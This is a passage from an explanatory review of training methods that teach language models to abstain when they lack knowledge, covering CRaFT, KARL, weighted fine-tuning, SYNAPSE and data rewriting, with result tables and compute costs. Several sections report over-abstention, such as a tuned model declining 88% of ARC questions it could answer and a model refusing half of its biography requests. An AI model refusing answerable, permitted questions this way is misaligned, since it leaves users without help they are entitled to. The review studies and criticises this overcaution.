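| Labels from correctness alone | 63.9% | 21.6% | 14.5% | 20.4 |
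| With the filter for expiring labels | 62.1% | 18.4% | 19.5% | 25.0 |
| With the certainty filter | 57.5% | 15.3% | 27.2% | 27.2 |
| CRaFT (both filters) | 53.3% | 9.6% | 37.1% | 34.0 |

Removing labels that might expire improved the score, with or without the certainty filter. But CRaFT still abstained too often in this test. Right answers fell by 13.5 points, compared with 2.9 for the basic method, and CRaFT scored higher because it removed far more wrong answers. With the older LLaMA2-7B-Chat, adding the filter for expiring labels to the certainty filter lowered the MMLU score from 13.0 to 12.5.

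### Updating the label during training

A developer can also measure a model's knowledge as training proceeds, rather than predict from a trial run how it will change. *KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) does this with reinforcement learning, in which a model produces several answers to a question and training makes the better-rewarded ones more probable. If at least one answer is right, KARL treats the question as within the model's knowledge, and gives right answers +1 and both wrong answers and abstentions −1. If none is right, abstentions get +1 and wrong answers −1. In the example above, the reward for "I don't know" would switch from +1 to −1 once "Punta Gorda" began to appear among the model's answers.

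Simpler reward schemes with fixed rewards, such as +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, can lead to what Gao and colleagues call the abstention trap. If a group contains six wrong answers and two abstentions, the average reward is −0.75, so abstaining is 0.75 better than average and becomes more probable. Early in training, groups like this outnumber the others that affect abstention, and the model can end up abstaining on everything. Every response then earns the same reward, so the model stops learning.

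KARL's own rewards also favour abstaining when a group has no right answer, so training has two stages. The first uses part of the data and rewards only right answers, so groups without one have no effect. This strengthens the model's recall before the second stage applies the KARL rewards to all the data.

The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on NaturalQuestions, a set of questions people had typed into a search engine, and also tested it on the multiple-choice science questions in ARC-Challenge.

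| Method | NaturalQuestions: right | NaturalQuestions: abstained | NaturalQuestions: wrong | ARC: right | ARC: abstained | ARC: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 38.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% | 81.7% | 0.3% | 18.0% |
| R-Tuning | 24.8% | 56.8% | 18.4% | 10.3% | 87.8% | 1.9% |
| Fixed rewards | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% | 71.9% | 18.1% | 10.0% |
| Reward for right answers only | 56.3% | 0% | 43.7% | 82.4% | 0% | 17.6% |
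| KARL | 42.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% | 80.0% | 9.1% | 10.9% |

R-Tuning's result on ARC is an extreme case of over-abstention. The original model answered 82% of the questions correctly, but the trained model declined to answer 88% of them. KARL kept nearly all of the original model's right answers and cut its wrong ones by about two fifths. KARL still seems to abstain too often on NaturalQuestions, since the model rewarded only for right answers answered 13.6 points more of the questions correctly.

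Requiring only one right answer is also a lenient test of knowledge. If a model answers a question correctly 10% of the time and the group has eight answers, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57%. So in more than half of cases, training would penalise the model for declining a question it gets wrong 90% of the time. KARL's labels also stop changing when training ends, so a later factual update could make the learned abstentions out of date again.

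### Weighting examples by how well the model knows them

*What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) replaces the division into known and unknown with a score. A base model answers each training question five times, with different solved examples in the prompt, and another model judges the answers. The share that are right sets how strongly that example affects fine-tuning:

weight = (5 × share right + 1) ÷ 6

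A fact has a weight of 1 if the model always gets it right and 1/6 if it never does. In the second case, the training text also has an "I don't know" marker after the correct answer. At test time, the model can give an answer and flag it as doubtful.

With Llama 3.2-3B, accuracy was up to two points lower than after ordinary fine-tuning. The model put the marker on far fewer right answers than a version of R-Tuning that used the same marker. But the paper's figures also imply that it flagged far fewer wrong ones:

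| Dataset | Right answers flagged: R-Tuning | Right answers flagged: weighted | Wrong answers flagged: R-Tuning | Wrong answers flagged: weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval (general) | 50% | 11% | 90% | 56% |
| MedQA (medicine) | 75% | 22% | 90% | 51% |
| SciQ (science) | 44% | 4% | 74% | 22% |

On HaluEval and MedQA, the marker separated right from wrong answers better than R-Tuning's did. On SciQ, it was rarely wrong when it flagged an answer as an error, but it missed nearly four fifths of the errors. One possible reason is that the low weight on unknown facts also weakens the training signal for the marker.

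The scores come from the base model, so they can go out of date just as R-Tuning's labels can. The low weight on facts the model lacks should slow this down, because the model learns less from them. It also makes the method a poor choice for an update meant to add those facts.

### Adding facts together with questions to decline

A developer who adds facts to a model knows which ones the update contains and can write the labels to match. Zheng, Shao and colleagues (2026) did this in *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs*, using fictional events set between 2030 and 2035, such as a Typhoon Kael in Japan. Their method, SYNAPSE, trains a model first on invented news articles about the events, then on pairs of replies to make one reply in each pair more probable than the other.

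In SYNAPSE, the preferred reply to a question about a new fact gives the new answer, and the rejected reply is outdated, invented or an abstention. For a question the update doesn't cover, such as the exact temperature on the day of the typhoon, the preferred reply is an abstention. SEAT also pairs new facts with questions the model should decline, but it copies the original model's behaviour instead of using written replies. Some of SYNAPSE's written replies give December 2035 as the model's knowledge cutoff, so the update also changes the model's statements about itself.

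The second stage makes a large difference. Before any training, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct abstained on 82.9% of unanswerable questions about the fictional world. After training on articles covering 150 facts, it abstained on 1.4%. The full method returned the rate to 82.9%, although another table in the paper gives 70% for what appears to be the same model.

Zheng and colleagues then varied the share of training pairs that taught abstention. Raising it from 10% to 50% lowered accuracy on the new facts by 6.2% and raised abstention on unanswerable questions by nearly 53%. They don't specify whether these are percentage points or relative changes. If abstention started at 40%, for example, a rise of 53 points would bring it to 93%, but a relative rise of 53% would bring it to only 61%.

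The order of the training data also affected the results. SYNAPSE adds general training pairs to protect the model's other abilities. Alternating these with the event pairs at every training step gave 89.5% accuracy but only 2.9% abstention. Alternating in longer blocks gave 77.9% accuracy and 82.9% abstention, so a developer who compared only accuracy would have chosen the model that almost never abstained.

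The result also varies between models. After an update with 542 new facts, Olmo-3-7B's abstention rate fell from 77% to 66%, while Gemma-3-4B's rose from 67% to 75%. All these tests involved a single update. In a series of updates, a model would need to start answering some questions it had learned to decline, such as questions about a 2036 tournament once an update covered it. Zheng and colleagues leave this for future work.

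### Abstaining when the facts are available

Excessive abstention can also stop a model from using facts in its prompt. Zheng and colleagues tested several methods that search a store of new facts and add the results to the prompt, without changing the model's weights. With these methods, Llama-3.1-8B abstained 72.53% of the time and was right only 17.09% of the time. They say in one place that the model abstained even when the relevant facts were present, and in another that the methods often failed to retrieve those facts, in which case abstaining would have been right.

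A simpler method in the same paper put 32 retrieved facts in the prompt, and Llama then answered 96% of direct questions about single facts correctly. This suggests that retrieval was the main problem, since Llama evidently used new facts when they were in the prompt.

Questions about consequences, such as how a disaster affected local jobs, give better evidence of excessive caution. Models given facts in the prompt abstained on 44% of these questions. Llama answered 41% correctly with 32 facts in the prompt and 84% after SYNAPSE training. However, the supplied facts describe the event but not necessarily its effects, so the model had to infer a plausible consequence, which SYNAPSE trains models to do. Some developers would prefer abstention, especially if users might mistake a plausible guess for a reported fact.

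### The cost of mapping knowledge again

R-Tuning, CRaFT and weighted fine-tuning all depend on a record of what the model knows, which becomes less accurate with each update. Refitting a threshold takes a few hundred labelled questions per task, but these methods need a grade for every fact in the training set. To grade 791,060 facts from Arabic Wikipedia for *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private*, Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) asked five open models about each fact in Arabic and English, sampling eight answers per question. They counted a fact as known if at least 75% of the answers were right, weakly known if at least 25% but less than 75% were right, and unknown otherwise.

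| Model | GPU-hours for one full map |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | about 56 |
| Gemma-4-12B | about 310 |
| Gemma-4-31B | about 670 |
| Qwen3.6-35B and gpt-oss-120B, with reasoning | about 2,000 to 2,800 each |

Remapping Gemma-4-12B every week would take about 16,000 GPU-hours a year. Most of this is avoidable, because when a single sampled answer was wrong, the fact was unknown 91% to 97% of the time. Separating known from weakly known facts took at least four answers. Aijaz and colleagues therefore suggest asking once about each fact and sampling more answers only where the first is right. This would reduce the computation to between a third and a half of the original amount for the reasoning models, and to less than a fifth for Gemma-4-12B.

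A probe on the model's activations could further reduce the compute needed for the first pass. It separated known from unknown facts with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.95 before the model had written anything. The researchers estimate that a full map of Gemma-4-12B would then take about 24 GPU-hours, but they tested the probe only on clear cases, leaving out weakly known facts. A developer would also have to check the probe after each update, since probes can become less accurate as the model changes.

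These savings depend partly on the choice of facts. Most were obscure, and each model did not know between 67% and 93% of them in each language. If a model knew half the facts in a training set and the rate of false alarms were similar, only about 80% of its wrong first answers would be about facts it did not know.

A map of a model's knowledge made before an update would fail on the facts the update added. It would probably do better on untouched facts than a map borrowed from another model, and even different models tend to lack the same facts. One model's list of unknown facts was 76% to 99% correct for a model from another family. Small changes between maps can be noise. When the researchers questioned Gemma-4-12B again without changing it, 99% of a sample of unknown facts kept their grade, but only 60% of weakly known ones did.

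The model's own abstentions cannot replace a map of its knowledge. Llama-3.1-8B expressed doubt in at least one of its eight answers for 51.5% of the facts it lacked in Arabic, but for only 5.0% of those it lacked in English.

### Rewriting the training data

A developer can also remove facts the model doesn't know from the training answers, instead of labelling them as unknown. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) split each answer in a general instruction dataset into separate claims. For each factual claim, they wrote five questions and sampled two answers to each question from the base model. They kept the claim if at least two questions produced a supporting answer and no more than two produced a contradicting one. Another model then rewrote the training answer without the rejected claims, or replaced it with a refusal if too little remained.

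They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on 3,468 of these examples and asked it for biographies of 500 people. Wikipedia supported 56% of its claims, up from 36% with ordinary fine-tuning. But it declined 252 of the 500 requests, up from 4, and the number of supported claims fell by half. Among questions containing invented words, it declined 79% of the unanswerable ones, up from 51%. The reported precision implies that it also declined 47% of the answerable ones, up from 24%.

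A further experiment by Becker and colleagues helps explain why teaching a model to abstain often fails. They kept the number of refusals in the training data at 302 and varied only which factual claims the other answers contained. When the model knew all these claims, it declined to write 214 of the 500 biographies. When it knew half, it declined 13, and when it knew none, it declined 4. The refusal examples therefore had little effect when the rest of the data trained the model to state things it didn't know. The difference is large, although the test covered only one model and one dataset, and the answers also contained fewer claims when all were unknown.

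The method takes a lot of computation, since it needs ten sampled answers for every factual claim and a stronger model to write the questions, judge the answers and rewrite the text. The researchers consider it more useful for diagnosis than as a complete method for preparing large training sets. It also removes the kind of fact that an update is meant to add. It would suit general instruction training after a factual update if the developer retested the claims first, because the rewriting would otherwise remove facts the model had just learned.
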